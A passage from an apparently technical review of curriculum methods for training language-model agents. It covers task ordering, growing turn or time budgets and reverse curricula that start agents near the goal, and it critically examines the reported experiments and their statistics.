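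The full curriculum raised the larger model's score by 2.5 points compared with no curriculum. About three-quarters of that gain came from ALFWorld. On the other two benchmarks, the model made three more successful purchases out of 200 on WebShop and gave one more correct answer out of 200 on InterCode-SQL. For the smaller model, ordering tasks by length alone did no better than no ordering. The full curriculum raised its score by 1.15 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance because repeated runs of the full method had a standard deviation of 0.63.

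This comparison comes closer to testing the effect of order than the GRADUS experiments do, because every version draws on the same pool of pairs. However, the easiest pairs appear in all three phases and the hardest only in the last, so the curriculum also changes how often the model trains on each pair. Gao and colleagues do not report whether the version without a curriculum received the same number of updates.

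### Turning failures into new tasks

WebRL (Qi et al., 2024) is an early example of a curriculum that generates its own tasks during training. Its agents use working copies of websites, including a shop, a discussion forum and a code repository. Few training tasks existed for these sites, so Qi and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on roughly a thousand examples, then ran eight phases of reinforcement learning, each with 500 new tasks.

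In each phase of WebRL, GPT-4o writes new instructions modelled on ones the agent has failed. A critic network predicts the agent's chance of success on each instruction from the starting page. WebRL keeps instructions with a predicted chance between 0.05 and 0.75 and uses GPT-4o to remove tasks the sites cannot support. Because the critic keeps training with the agent, the selection can adapt to the agent's progress, unlike a fixed list of easy and hard tasks.

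Some of the new tasks are clearer versions of the failed ones rather than harder ones, such as a request for a sales report that now specifies a yearly interval. These give the agent a way to succeed at something it previously could not do, but they also mean that the phases do not run strictly from easy to hard. Because the new tasks have no checker, a separate model classifies each attempt as a success or a failure. Its accuracy was about 80%, so some of the failures that prompt new tasks will have been successes.

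An 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 20.6% of 165 test tasks after fine-tuning and 42.4% after WebRL's eight phases. A version without the curriculum, which reused the first phase's tasks throughout, improved more slowly and levelled off lower. It trained on about 500 new tasks, while full WebRL trained on about 4,000. The comparison shows that generating more tasks helped, but not how much of the gain came from variety, suitable difficulty or order. Qi and colleagues could have isolated the effect of order by saving all 4,000 tasks and training another agent on them in random order.

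To prevent forgetting as the tasks changed, WebRL also saved successful trajectories from earlier phases and mixed some into later training. Without these trajectories, performance fell over time, even though the agent kept receiving new tasks.

### Deciding when to promote the agent

The simplest rule for moving an agent to the next level is to train it for a fixed number of steps or passes through the data, as Motwani and colleagues did with their chains of mathematics problems. A fixed schedule makes it easy to give a comparison run the same amount of training, but the agent advances whether or not it has learned the current level.

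An absolute threshold, such as 80% success, does check for learning. The theory behind those chains assumes this kind of threshold, but it is harder to set for realistic tasks. If a quarter of the tasks at some level are impossible or have faulty checkers, even a perfect agent will never reach 80%. A threshold that suits a strong model may also keep a weak one at the first level indefinitely.

*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold relative to the model's own performance on the first stage. Its models train on conversations in which the user reveals a mathematics or programming question one part at a time. The models do not use tools, but like agents, they can be misled later by an early wrong guess that stays in the history. In a tenth of the multi-turn training conversations, the user withholds some parts of the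 question, and the model is rewarded for declining to answer.

Training begins with complete questions. After an initial period, Li and colleagues record the average reward r̄_0 over a short window. They then split each question into two parts, and later three, four and five. The model moves up when its recent average reward r̄ satisfies

r̄ ≥ ρ · r̄_0

With the default ρ of 0.8, a model that earned 0.70 on complete questions must reach 0.56 before each promotion. After the five-part stage, the number of parts varies at random for the final 100 training steps. The table gives results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The score is the model's accuracy when the user reveals a question in parts, as a percentage of its accuracy when it receives all the parts at once. This score was 58.8% before training.

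| Promotion threshold ρ | Steps before the random stage | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 0 | 63.2% |
| 0.6 | 40 | 40.9% |
| 0.7 | 70 | 62.1% |
| 0.8 | 90 | 71.9% |
| 0.9 | 470 | 72.2% |
| 1.0 | more than 1,000 | 65.6% |

With a threshold of 0.8, the model did almost as well as with 0.9 and needed far less training, while the two lowest thresholds did worse than no curriculum at all. At 1.0, Li and colleagues report that the model got through the levels only by overfitting to the training questions. A model can therefore pass a threshold based on training tasks by memorising them, which a designer could avoid by measuring success on separate tasks. A relative threshold has another weakness, because a model that does badly in the first stage gets a low threshold for every later one.

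Li and colleagues use the same pool of questions with and without the curriculum, so their comparison mostly separates the effect of order from that of data selection. But the amount of training appears to differ. If the 100-step limit applies to every run, the default curriculum had 190 steps and the run without a curriculum had 100. Extra training cannot explain the whole pattern, because the run at 0.6 had 140 steps and scored 22 points lower than the run without a curriculum. This is puzzling, since both runs ended with the same 100 steps of random-length conversations. With only one score reported for each setting, it is unclear whether rapid promotion did lasting harm or results vary widely from run to run.

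### Supervised stages that change several things at once

Curricula also appear in supervised fine-tuning, where a success threshold is less natural. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small general-purpose agent model, goes through three stages of it, each of which increases the maximum example length and changes the data mixture. The percentages below are shares of the tokens the model learns to produce.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
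|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum context, in tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
| Science and mathematics reasoning | 82.7% | 47.8% | 22.4% |
| General instructions | 11.6% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Agent trajectories | 5.7% | 29.5% | 68.9% |

The lab thinks the model should have a strong foundation in reasoning before training focuses on long interactions. This is plausible, but comparing the three checkpoints could not test it. If the last checkpoint were better at long agent tasks, the cause could be the longer context, the twelvefold rise in the share of agent data, or more training. Reasoning problems and agent trajectories also differ in kind, so it is not obvious that this sequence runs from easy to hard.

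Separating these explanations would take several training runs. One run could lengthen the context while keeping the mixture fixed, and another could change the mixture while using the full context from the start. To test order, the lab would also need to train on the same examples in random order, for the same number of tokens. Even then, context length and data selection are partly inseparable, because a 200,000-token trajectory does not fit into the first stage unless the lab truncates it. Turn limits have a similar effect in reinforcement learning, since an agent cannot succeed at a task that needs more turns than the limit allows.

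## Curricula that lengthen the agent's budget of turns or time

Because a turn limit rules out longer tasks, a developer can build a curriculum by starting with a small interaction budget and increasing it. The agent trains on the same mixture of tasks throughout, so the developer doesn't have to sort or rewrite any. Several papers on this method call the budget a "horizon", although giving the agent more turns doesn't change a task's own horizon.

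### What a short budget changes

With a budget of K turns, the software stops any attempt that reaches the limit, and an unfinished attempt normally gets a reward of 0. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail, so the agent learns only from tasks it can finish within K turns. Raising K lets it learn from longer tasks too, and the developer doesn't need to know in advance which tasks need more turns.

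The limit also changes what counts as success on the remaining tasks. With a budget of 10 turns, an agent that wanders around a website and would reach the right page on turn 14 scores 0, the same as one that would never find it, so training favours direct routes.

A shorter budget does not make a task easier. If the agent behaves the same way whatever the limit, stopping it early can only turn successes into failures. Curricula that use shorter tasks or start the agent near the goal raise the success rate directly. Because a shorter budget does not, the theoretical case for training on short tasks first does not fully apply to it.

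A short budget saves compute. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight succeeds in 8 turns and the other seven fail by reaching the turn limit. The group uses 358 turns with a budget of 50 and 78 with a budget of 10, but GRPO gives the attempts the same advantages in both cases. The shorter failures may also make the update less noisy, since they contain fewer routine turns.

### Schedules set before training

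In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) introduced a curriculum called test-time interaction (TTI). They trained Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, to use websites. Their training method was simpler than GRPO. The model attempts tasks and learns to imitate its successful attempts.

The first experiments used fixed budgets on WebArena, a benchmark built on working copies of websites. When trained with 5 turns, the agent learned quickly but then got worse, and it often stopped too early when the test allowed 30. When trained with 20 turns, it learned slowly. At first it picked up habits such as going back or trying random links, because these actions had appeared in attempts that happened to succeed.

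The two schedules they tried next set the budget h_i for training iteration i:

Additive: h_i = min(h_min + i, h_max)

Multiplicative: h_i = min(h_min · i, h_max)

Both schedules started at 10 turns and were capped at 30. The additive schedule grew by one turn per iteration (10, 11, 12, 13), while the multiplicative one went from 10 to 20 to 30 and stayed there. After ten iterations, the multiplicative schedule scored 32.25% and the additive one 29.50%, a gap of less than two tasks on a 62-task test. The additive run also finished training at about 19 turns, although the test allowed 30, so any difference could come from the pace of growth or from the final budget.

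For their larger experiments, Shen and colleagues used a slightly slower version of the multiplicative schedule, with limits of 10, 20 and 20 turns in the first three iterations and 30 in every later one. They tested on all 812 WebArena tasks and on 427 tasks from WebVoyager, which uses real websites. Every agent had 30 turns at test time.

| Training budget | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
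| No training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Fixed at 10 turns | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Fixed at 30 turns | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| TTI, from 10 to 30 turns | 64.8% | 26.1% |

Training at a fixed 30 turns left the model 10.6 points worse on WebVoyager than no training. TTI also spent nine of its twelve WebVoyager iterations at 30 turns, so the two runs differed only in their first three iterations, yet they finished almost 20 points apart. Early habits may matter that much when a model learns by imitating its own successes. The table has only one score for each setting, so the gap may also reflect wide variation between runs.

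TTI's lead over the better fixed budget is less certain. It was 5.7 points on WebVoyager and 2.3 on WebArena, with standard errors of roughly 3.3 and 2.1 points from the limited number of test tasks alone. The large experiments also did not test a fixed budget of 20. In the smaller experiment, TTI beat that budget by nearly 3 points, or fewer than two of the 62 tasks, though TTI used 40% fewer training steps.

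Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, tested a similar idea with GRPO in five kinds of environment. AgentGym-RL is their software for training agents, and ScalingInter-RL is the curriculum. It raises the budget h_t at the end of each phase t:

h_(t+1) = h_t + δ_h

The budget rises in steps of δ_h turns. Xi and colleagues scheduled these steps by the length of an ordinary training run, not by the agent's progress.

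Runs with fixed budgets, in which the agent answered questions with a search engine, motivated the curriculum. With a limit of 10 turns, performance improved faster at first but then collapsed. With a limit of 5, training was stable but performance levelled off. The table compares the curriculum with ordinary reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. TextCraft is a text game about crafting items from ingredients, and SciWorld simulates simple science experiments.

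| Environment | Test tasks | Ordinary training | ScalingInter-RL | Extra tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (selected tasks) | 50 | 22.0% | 26.0% | 2 |
| Search questions | 400 | 34.0% | 38.3% | 17 |
| TextCraft | 100 | 89.0% | 91.0% | 2 |
| BabyAI | 90 | 92.2% | 96.7% | 4 |
| SciWorld | 200 | 50.5% | 57.0% | 13 |

The curriculum did better in all five environments, which is more persuasive than any single gain. The gains on WebArena and TextCraft were only two tasks each, and the WebArena baseline is uncertain because one passage of the paper gives it as 16% instead of 22%.

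### A budget that follows the agent's successes

Both schedules require the developer to choose the pace of growth and the final budget before training starts. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) instead bases the budget on the agent's successes, so the budget can shrink as well as grow.

They first trained separate 7-billion-parameter models at fixed budgets from 10 to 80 turns. On AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates nine everyday apps such as email and shopping, success rose from about 17% at 10 turns to about 60% at 30, then levelled off. A task counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. On BFCL, a benchmark of multi-turn function calls, performance levelled off at about 20 turns. Beyond those points, extra turns used more compute without any clear benefit.

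The controller, also called Elastic Horizon, tries to find that point during training. After each training step it does the following:

1. It records the lengths of the successful attempts and keeps the latest 100. Until it has at least 20, it leaves the budget alone.
2. It finds the 90th percentile of those lengths, B. Nine in ten recent successes took B turns or fewer.
3. It adds a headroom of Δ = 10 turns to get a target, which it keeps between 5 and 50.
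4. It moves the current budget K a tenth of the way towards the target: K_new = 0.9 · K + 0.1 · (B + 10).

Using the 90th percentile keeps a few needlessly long successes from inflating the budget. Headroom is necessary because no success can be longer than the budget it ran under, so without headroom the target could never exceed the length of the agent's past successes.

In one set of successful AppWorld attempts, recorded at training step 100, the median length was 14 turns, the 90th percentile was 37.2 and the longest was 50. This gives a target of 47.2. If the current budget is 50, the new one is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 47.2 = 49.7, before rounding. Repeated updates would lower the budget towards 47.2 if the lengths stayed the same, and further if the agent learned to finish in fewer turns.

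Zhang and colleagues compared the controller with two fixed budgets and with their own versions of the rising schedules. All runs used GRPO for 200 steps. Their version of TTI used budgets of 15, 20, 30 and then 50 turns, for 50 steps each, and their version of ScalingInter-RL raised the budget steadily from 10 turns to 50. The scores below are average success rates over eight attempts per task.

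| Training budget | AppWorld, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 7B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5% | 56.6% | 66.9% | 68.8% |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1% | 65.8% | 60.4% | 64.1% |
| TTI | 37.3% | 60.1% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| ScalingInter-RL | 36.2% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| Elastic Horizon | 39.5% | 77.9% | 71.6% | 73.6% |

For the 7-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, all three changing budgets beat both fixed ones. The differences among the three are small relative to the variation between runs, since each method's score had a standard deviation of 2.4 to 2.9 points over three runs. Elastic Horizon has a much larger lead with the 14-billion-parameter model, but those scores come from one run each.

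On BFCL, TTI left the smaller model 11 points below its score with a fixed budget of 15. This is the clearest warning that a schedule that only grows can exceed the length an agent can use well, and then cannot shrink again. The fixed budget of 50 was also unstable on BFCL, which fits this explanation.

Lengthening the budget does not by itself explain the result, though. ScalingInter-RL also ended at 50 turns and scored 69.1%, and TTI beat the fixed budget of 15 turns with the larger model. One difference is that ScalingInter-RL increased its budget steadily and reached 50 turns only at the end of training, whereas TTI jumped from 30 to 50 with a quarter of training left. That jump may have lowered TTI's score. Testing this would require a TTI run whose budget stopped growing at 20 or 30 turns.

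That missing run matters for AppWorld too. If performance levels off at 30 turns, a developer could stop the schedule there or train at 30 throughout. In the first set of experiments, the fixed budget of 30 scored about 60% when one success in eight attempts was enough. Elastic Horizon scored 56.9% on the same kind of measure. If the two figures are comparable, a well-chosen fixed budget does about as well, and the controller's main advantage is that developers don't have to train several models to find that budget. The controller also used less compute than the fixed budget of 50, reaching 50% success after 36.3 million tokens instead of 50.2 million.

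However, the controller's results depend heavily on its own settings. On AppWorld, a headroom of 5 turns gave 12.1%, 15 gave 25.9% and 20 gave 33.1%. Moving a fifth of the way to the target at each update, instead of a tenth, gave 30.9%. Elastic Horizon would have scored below both rising schedules with any of the alternative headroom or smoothing values that Zhang and colleagues report.

The paper attributes the uneven headroom results to variation between runs, but the gap between headrooms of 10 and 15 is 13.6 points, more than five times the method's measured standard deviation. Those two runs also ended with almost the same budget, 28.1 and 28.7 turns, so the final budget cannot explain the gap. The budget had also not fully settled in the main setting, where its standard deviation over the last 50 steps was 12.8 turns.

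### Hours instead of turns, and research tasks

For very long tasks, the cost of an attempt may rule out a full-length budget at the start. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *KLong*, trained a 106-billion-parameter model to reproduce the code behind machine-learning papers, which can take more than 12 hours per attempt. They limited the time instead of the number of turns, and raised the limit from stage to stage:

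T(1) < T(2) < … < T(M)

Under a time limit, the number of turns an agent gets depends on both its decisions and its hardware. An agent that starts a slow experiment may get only a few turns in an hour, and faster hardware gives every agent more turns.

The reward also differs. A second model judges the code against a detailed rubric, so an attempt that runs out of time can still earn partial credit. A short limit therefore shifts the emphasis to whatever the agent can complete early, rather than excluding long tasks as it does under a sparse reward.

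On PaperBench, a set of 20 papers to reproduce, KLong's score rose from 38.6 to 55.9 after supervised fine-tuning on long trajectories from a stronger model. Reinforcement learning with the growing time limits then raised it to 62.6. This 6.7-point gain is measured against the model before reinforcement learning, so it combines the effect of the extra training with any effect of the stages. Supervised fine-tuning had also lengthened the average attempt from 115 turns to 733 before the curriculum extended any time limit.

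In *Long-MDR*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to answer research questions by searching the web and inspecting images, and expanded its budget in stages to 75 tool-use turns. They argue that a weak agent given 75 turns mostly produces long runs of useless actions after it loses the right line of inquiry.

In a comparison run with the limit fixed at 75 turns from the start, early validation scores were close to those of a run limited to 25 turns. With more training, the 75-turn run's scores fell, while those of the main run, with its growing budget, improved.

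The early comparison supports starting with a small budget, at least as a way to save compute. The later decline is harder to interpret because the two runs differed in more than their budgets. Both began with guidance from a stronger teacher model, but the main run dropped it after a short warm-up, while the fixed-budget run kept it. The main run also included a rescue procedure that returned to an earlier checkpoint when the agent's choices became too uniform and its reward stopped rising.

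### Longer attempts and new skills

A higher score after the budget grows is weak evidence that the agent has learned a harder skill, because extra turns can help even an agent that has learned nothing. Before training their model, Shen and colleagues prompted it to check its work again whenever it declared a task finished. One such prompt raised success on the 62 WebArena tasks from 23.8% to 26.1%. Xi and colleagues found that all the models they tested, trained or not, did better when given more turns at test time.

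Checkpoints should therefore have the same budget at test time, as they did in the TTI experiments. In Tang and colleagues' main run, the last point on the validation curve came from a test with a 75-turn limit. Unless the earlier tests had the same limit, part of the curve's rise could come from the extra turns.

An equal test budget removes that problem but leaves another. During training, the agent limited to 10 turns learned to make its attempts shorter and shorter, so it finished early at test time even though it could have used 30 turns. An agent trained with a longer budget might beat it merely by continuing to look, using searches and clicks that both agents could already perform.

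Action counts give some idea of what changed. Once TTI's budget reached 30 turns, the agent went back to earlier pages and opened Bing more often, and its success rate rose at the same time. In one task, which was to find an apple pie recipe with good ratings and many reviews, an early checkpoint kept returning to the first recipe it had found, while the fully trained agent gave up on unsuitable recipes and tried others. This looks like a useful new strategy, though the example covers only one task.

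More exploration can also make an agent worse. On WebVoyager's Amazon tasks, TTI scored 48.3%, while the agent trained at 10 turns scored 74.1%. On the GitHub tasks, the scores were 45.2% and 70.9%. Shen and colleagues found that the TTI agent sometimes left these sites to search elsewhere instead of using their filters and sorting tools. Xi and colleagues describe a similar fault in their own trained agent, which reached the right web pages but then kept clicking and scrolling to no purpose.

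Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their controller responds to the number of turns a task takes, not to its conceptual difficulty. It also measures only successes. If an agent solves many tasks that involve updating a long list but no conceptually difficult ones, the budget will depend on the length of the lists.

TextCraft comes closer to showing which kind of task improved, because it sorts tasks by the number of levels in the crafting recipe. ScalingInter-RL and ordinary training scored the same on one- and two-level recipes. The curriculum raised success from 72% to 76% on three-level recipes and from 0% to 33% on four-level recipes. These gains are what one would expect if longer budgets taught the agent to handle deeper recipes, but each is one extra success, because the test had 25 three-level recipes and 3 four-level recipes.

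A more direct check would test every checkpoint at several budgets. Suppose the checkpoint from a 10-turn stage solves 40% of tasks with 10 turns and 55% with 30, and the final checkpoint also solves 55% with 30. The later stages added nothing to the success rate, because the early checkpoint does as well when given the extra turns. If the early checkpoint instead stays at 40% with 30 turns, the later stages changed how the agent uses the extra turns. Testing whether the agent learned a harder skill or just became more persistent would still require tasks that are hard for reasons besides their length.

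## Curricula that start the agent near the goal

Starting the agent near the goal makes success more likely because fewer steps remain, whereas a smaller interaction budget does not. Roboticists used this idea, called a reverse curriculum, to teach a robot arm to fit a ring over a peg. With a language-model agent, the developer takes a successful trajectory, called the reference, replays most of it in the environment, and lets the agent finish the task. Each time the agent learns to finish reliably, the developer replays less of the reference, until the agent does the whole task itself.

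### One household task, learned backwards

Suppose an agent in ALFWorld, the household simulator, has to put a chilled apple on the kitchen counter. The reference takes ten actions:

1. Go to the dining table, which is empty.
2. Go to the sink, which is also empty.
3. Go to the side table, where there is an apple.
4. Take the apple.
5. Go to the fridge.
6. Open the fridge.
7. Chill the apple.
8. Close the fridge.
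9. Go to the counter.
10. Put the apple down.

Training might begin by replaying the first nine actions, so that the agent only has to put the apple down. It then replays only the first six, so the agent must also chill the apple and carry it to the counter. With three replayed, the agent must also pick the apple up. Finally, nothing is replayed, and the agent must search the kitchen as well.

An agent that gets each step right 70% of the time succeeds in 24% of attempts when it has four steps left. Only 11% of its groups of eight attempts contain no success, compared with about 80% when it must do all ten steps. The real figures should be better because the agent has already practised the last step.

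As with the chains of mathematics problems, the agent repeats the steps it has already learned from each new start, so it is less likely to forget them. However, the replayed actions and observations stay in the agent's history. At the first three starts, the replayed actions include finding the apple, so the agent doesn't practice searching, which may be the hardest part, until the end of the curriculum.

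### Reusing successful attempts

The references can come from the agent itself. *CRPS* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) saves the agent's occasional successes and restarts later attempts from points partway through them. A controller adjusts the restart point as the agent improves, so that outcomes stay mixed. On ALFWorld and the simulated shop WebShop, this reduced the share of groups of attempts with identical outcomes and beat both ordinary GRPO and plain replay of old experience. The method needs no teacher, but it cannot start until the agent has succeeded at least once.

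The ROLL team at Alibaba used references from either the agent or a stronger model to train ROME, a 30-billion-parameter agent for programming and command-line work. Their technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), divides a trajectory into chunks, each running from one interaction with the environment to the next. A chunk is crucial if the agent succeeds much more often when it starts just after the chunk than just before it. For example, chilling the apple would be crucial if the agent succeeded 90% of the time when the apple was already cold but 20% of the time when it had to chill the apple itself.

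The simplest version, Sequential Rollback, starts the agent at the last chunk and then moves the start back. The report follows it on one very hard training task. Ordinary sampling produced only failures on this task, but rollback gave the agent successes to learn from. Its success rate dropped whenever the start moved back past a crucial chunk. After about 75 training steps, the agent began to succeed from the original start, while the run with ordinary sampling did not. The example clearly illustrates how the method works, but it covers only one task, which was in the training set.

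Sequential Rollback wastes effort when the crucial chunk comes early, because the agent must first work through every later position. The team therefore started attempts from several positions at once, spread evenly or at random along the reference. On a small subset of the training data, this raised average success when the agent began at the original start, and success on the hardest task. The full method also trains the model to imitate the replayed chunks, so some of the gain may come from imitation.

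In a later post, *Save, Load and Learn*, Li, Wang and He (2026) named the approach rollback-based curriculum learning. They define it as training that starts near the end of a verified success and moves to earlier points as the model improves. The technical report found that a version that dropped this strict backward order was more efficient on its own data.

### Separate credit for getting there and for finishing

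As the start moves further from the goal, attempts get longer and GRPO again penalises good early actions for later mistakes. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this in *Depth Before Breadth* by splitting each attempt in two.

They begin with the set of situations the agent can already handle, which they call its capability region:

C_η(π) = {c : p_π(c) ≥ η}

Here c is a situation, meaning the task and everything that has happened so far, and p_π(c) is the chance that the model π completes the task from there. The region contains every situation where that chance is at least η. An agent just outside the region may be far from the goal but only a few actions from a situation it can handle. It then mainly has to learn how to get into the region, because it has largely learned how to finish from there.

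The training update has three steps:

1. From a start near the edge of the region, the agent generates eight short openings, called prefixes. During the backward stage each is five actions long.
2. From each distinct situation e that the prefixes reach, the agent tries to finish the task twice. The value V(e) is the share of those two continuations that succeed.
3. The actions in a prefix get the advantage V(e) minus the average V over all eight prefixes. The actions in a continuation get its own reward minus that of the other continuation from the same situation.

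Suppose four prefixes end with the agent at the fridge, holding the apple, and four end with it empty-handed in the same wrong corner. From the fridge, one continuation succeeds and one fails, so V is 0.5. From the corner, both fail, so V is 0. The average over the eight prefixes is 0.25, so the prefixes that fetch the apple get an advantage of +0.25 and the others get −0.25. The successful continuation from the fridge gets +1 and the failed one gets −1. An attempt that fetches the apple but then fails to chill it is rewarded for the first part and penalised for the second, whereas GRPO would penalise both. Two continuations give only a rough estimate of V, and if every continuation fails, the advantages for both prefixes and continuations are zero.

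Training has two stages. In the reverse stage, the start moves back three actions whenever the agent's success rate from the current start reaches a threshold, 60% on ALFWorld and 78% on WebShop. The stage ends once the agent can solve most training tasks from the beginning. By then it has mostly practised in situations close to the references. In the forward stage, every attempt begins at the original start and the prefixes gradually get longer, so the agent also learns to finish from situations it reached by its own choices.

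On WebShop, eight prefixes reached an average of 4.1 distinct situations early in the reverse stage and 2.2 late in it. The average rose to 6.7 early in the forward stage, then settled at 4.9. This supports the claim that the forward stage takes the agent off the reference path. However, part of the rise could come from the change of starting point, because the first actions on WebShop include free-text searches, which can vary widely.

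The table compares success rates for Qwen2.5 models of two sizes. GiGPO is a variant of GRPO that compares individual actions taken from the same state, and it doesn't use references or a curriculum.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| CRPS | 83.0% | 86.0% | 61.0% | 74.0% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 65.0% | 72.8% |
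| Depth Before Breadth | 90.1% | 96.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |

Du and colleagues took the first three rows from the GiGPO and CRPS papers, so differences in setup could account for some of the gaps. Their own ALFWorld scores have standard deviations of 2.0 and 1.4 points, but these come from testing one checkpoint three times, each time on 128 of the same 140 tasks, so they don't measure how much the scores would change if the model were trained again. On ALFWorld, the smaller model's lead over GiGPO is about four tasks in 128.

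Depth Before Breadth also had a successful reference for every training task, which GRPO and GiGPO did not. This could matter a great deal on WebShop, where *Agent-G2* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning on expert trajectories brought the same 1.5-billion-parameter model to 69.5%, higher than any of the three baselines in the table. A fairer baseline would fine-tune on the references and then apply GRPO.

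Du and colleagues tested the parts of their method on WebShop with the smaller model:

| Stages | Separate credit | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse only | None | 68.8% |
| Reverse, then forward | None | 74.7% |
| Reverse, then forward | Reverse stage only | 76.6% |
| Reverse, then forward | Both stages | 80.2% |

The full method beats the plain reverse curriculum by 11.4 points, and the forward stage accounts for about half of that gain. The contribution of each step is less certain, because the full method's score has a standard deviation of 3.9 points even without retraining. The table has no run with only the forward stage or with starting points in random order, so it doesn't show whether the agent needed to learn backwards first.

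### How far back competence reaches

The training success rate is a poor measure of progress in a reverse curriculum, because whenever it rises, the start moves farther from the goal and the rate falls again. Du and colleagues measured progress more directly by starting training checkpoints 20, 40 and 60 from many points along a reference and plotting each checkpoint's success rate on a single attempt against the share of steps remaining.

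Later checkpoints succeeded from starting points further from the goal. Du and colleagues set the edge of the capability region at 80% success, and by checkpoint 60 that edge was where about 60% of the steps remained. In the apple task, such an agent would reliably finish once it was holding the apple but could not yet reliably find one.

This plot compares every checkpoint on the same set of positions, so an improvement can't come from an easier test. A sharp drop between neighbouring positions would also locate a crucial chunk in the ROLL team's sense. Because every test begins with a history of correct actions, the plot doesn't show how well the agent recovers from its own early mistakes.

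### Whether the start has to move backwards

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Start, How to Move*, separately tested the starting position and how it moves during training. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 100 tasks from the function-calling benchmark BFCL and tested them on 100 others, always starting from the beginning of the task. Their threshold rule moves the start earlier when at least 12 of 16 attempts succeed and later when at most one does. The scores average three attempts per task.

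| Starting positions in training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the beginning (GRPO) | 22.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| Threshold rule by user turn, first start at the beginning | 22.0% | 53.7% | 55.0% |
| Threshold rule by user turn, first start near the end | 24.3% | 55.0% | 59.0% |
| Threshold rule by tool call, first start near the end | 23.3% | 54.3% | 56.0% |
| Random position | 29.0% | 56.7% | 56.0% |
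| Position chosen from past outcomes | 30.0% | 60.0% | 60.7% |

The second and third rows differ only in where the agent first starts. Starting near the end did better at all three model sizes, by 1.3 to 4.0 points. This seems to be because fewer groups failed entirely, as expected. In the 8-billion-parameter model's first recorded measurement, the share that failed was 43% for GRPO and 26% for the run that started near the end.

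Random positions matched or beat the tool-call threshold rule at every size, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the agent must learn the steps in order from last to first. The best method estimates the success rate p from each position and favours positions where 16 attempts are likely to include both successes and failures. The probability of this is 1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16, which is at least 97% for any p between 0.2 and 0.8. Many positions are therefore almost equally useful, which may be why random choice works so well.

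Random positions did less well on three BFCL categories that were absent from training, such as tasks with a missing tool. They tied with the tool-call threshold rule at the smallest model size and trailed it by 4.3 points and 1.0 point at the two larger sizes. Choosing positions from past outcomes still scored highest at all three sizes. Kim and colleagues trained each model only once, so the smaller differences in either test could be due to chance.

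Agent-G2 provides further evidence that the pace of shortening the replay matters. Wang and colleagues measured how often different schedules gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model, partway through training on ALFWorld, a start from which it succeeded 40% to 60% of the time. Three schedules that shortened the replay at a preset pace did so for only 15% to 23% of groups, mostly because they replayed too much. A schedule that adjusted the replay to the batch's average success rate did so for 62%. The band is rather narrow, since groups outside it can still include both successes and failures, but the adjusting schedule also led to a higher final score. With the same GRPO training, it reached 93.8%, compared with 83.6% for a linear schedule. Agent-G2 itself, which also varies the replay from task to task, reached 95.3%.

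### Both directions in distillation

A curriculum over the parts of a trajectory can also help when the agent learns from a teacher instead of a reward. In on-policy distillation, the student model acts, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of a stronger teacher in the same situations. The student gets feedback on every token, so it learns even from failed attempts. But the student's early mistakes lead to situations unfamiliar to the teacher, whose guidance then becomes unreliable.

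Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TCOD*, limit this by having the student take only k turns at first. At training step n, the limit is

k = k_start + ⌊n/η⌋

In this formula, η sets how quickly k grows and is unrelated to the success threshold above. With the usual settings of k_start = 1 and η = 2, the student takes 11 turns by training step 20. In the front-to-back version, the student takes the first k turns of the task and stops. In the back-to-front version, the software replays all but the last k turns of a successful teacher trajectory, and the student continues from there.

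The table gives success rates on ALFWorld with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The hard set contains 121 training tasks that the teacher failed in all ten attempts.

| Distillation | 3B, seen | 3B, unseen | 3B, hard | 7B, seen | 7B, unseen | 7B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 65.7% | 60.5% | 10.7% | 75.4% | 72.1% | 13.2% |
| Front to back | 81.4% | 79.2% | 9.9% | 82.1% | 76.1% | 18.2% |
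| Back to front | 77.9% | 70.9% | 13.2% | 86.4% | 77.6% | 20.7% |

The smaller student did better with the front-to-back curriculum on the seen and unseen tasks, and the larger one did better with back to front. In a second set of experiments with a different teacher, the two directions' average scores over three benchmarks differed by less than a point whenever the pace was the same. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the student's part short at first, whichever end it starts from.

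The larger student solved 20.7% of the hard set, 14 points more than the teacher's 6.6%. This comparison favours the student because the tasks were selected based on the teacher's failures. The student also solved about nine more of the 121 tasks than one distilled without a curriculum. That gain is better evidence that it learned something beyond the references, since the back-to-front version had no references for these tasks.

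Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use a related method in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*. The teacher takes each turn with a probability that falls from 1 to 0 over the first 80% of training, and the student takes the other turns. This raised success rates by an average of 25.5% (relative) over ordinary on-policy distillation. The method needs no stored successes, but the teacher has to act throughout most of the training.

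### What a reverse curriculum requires

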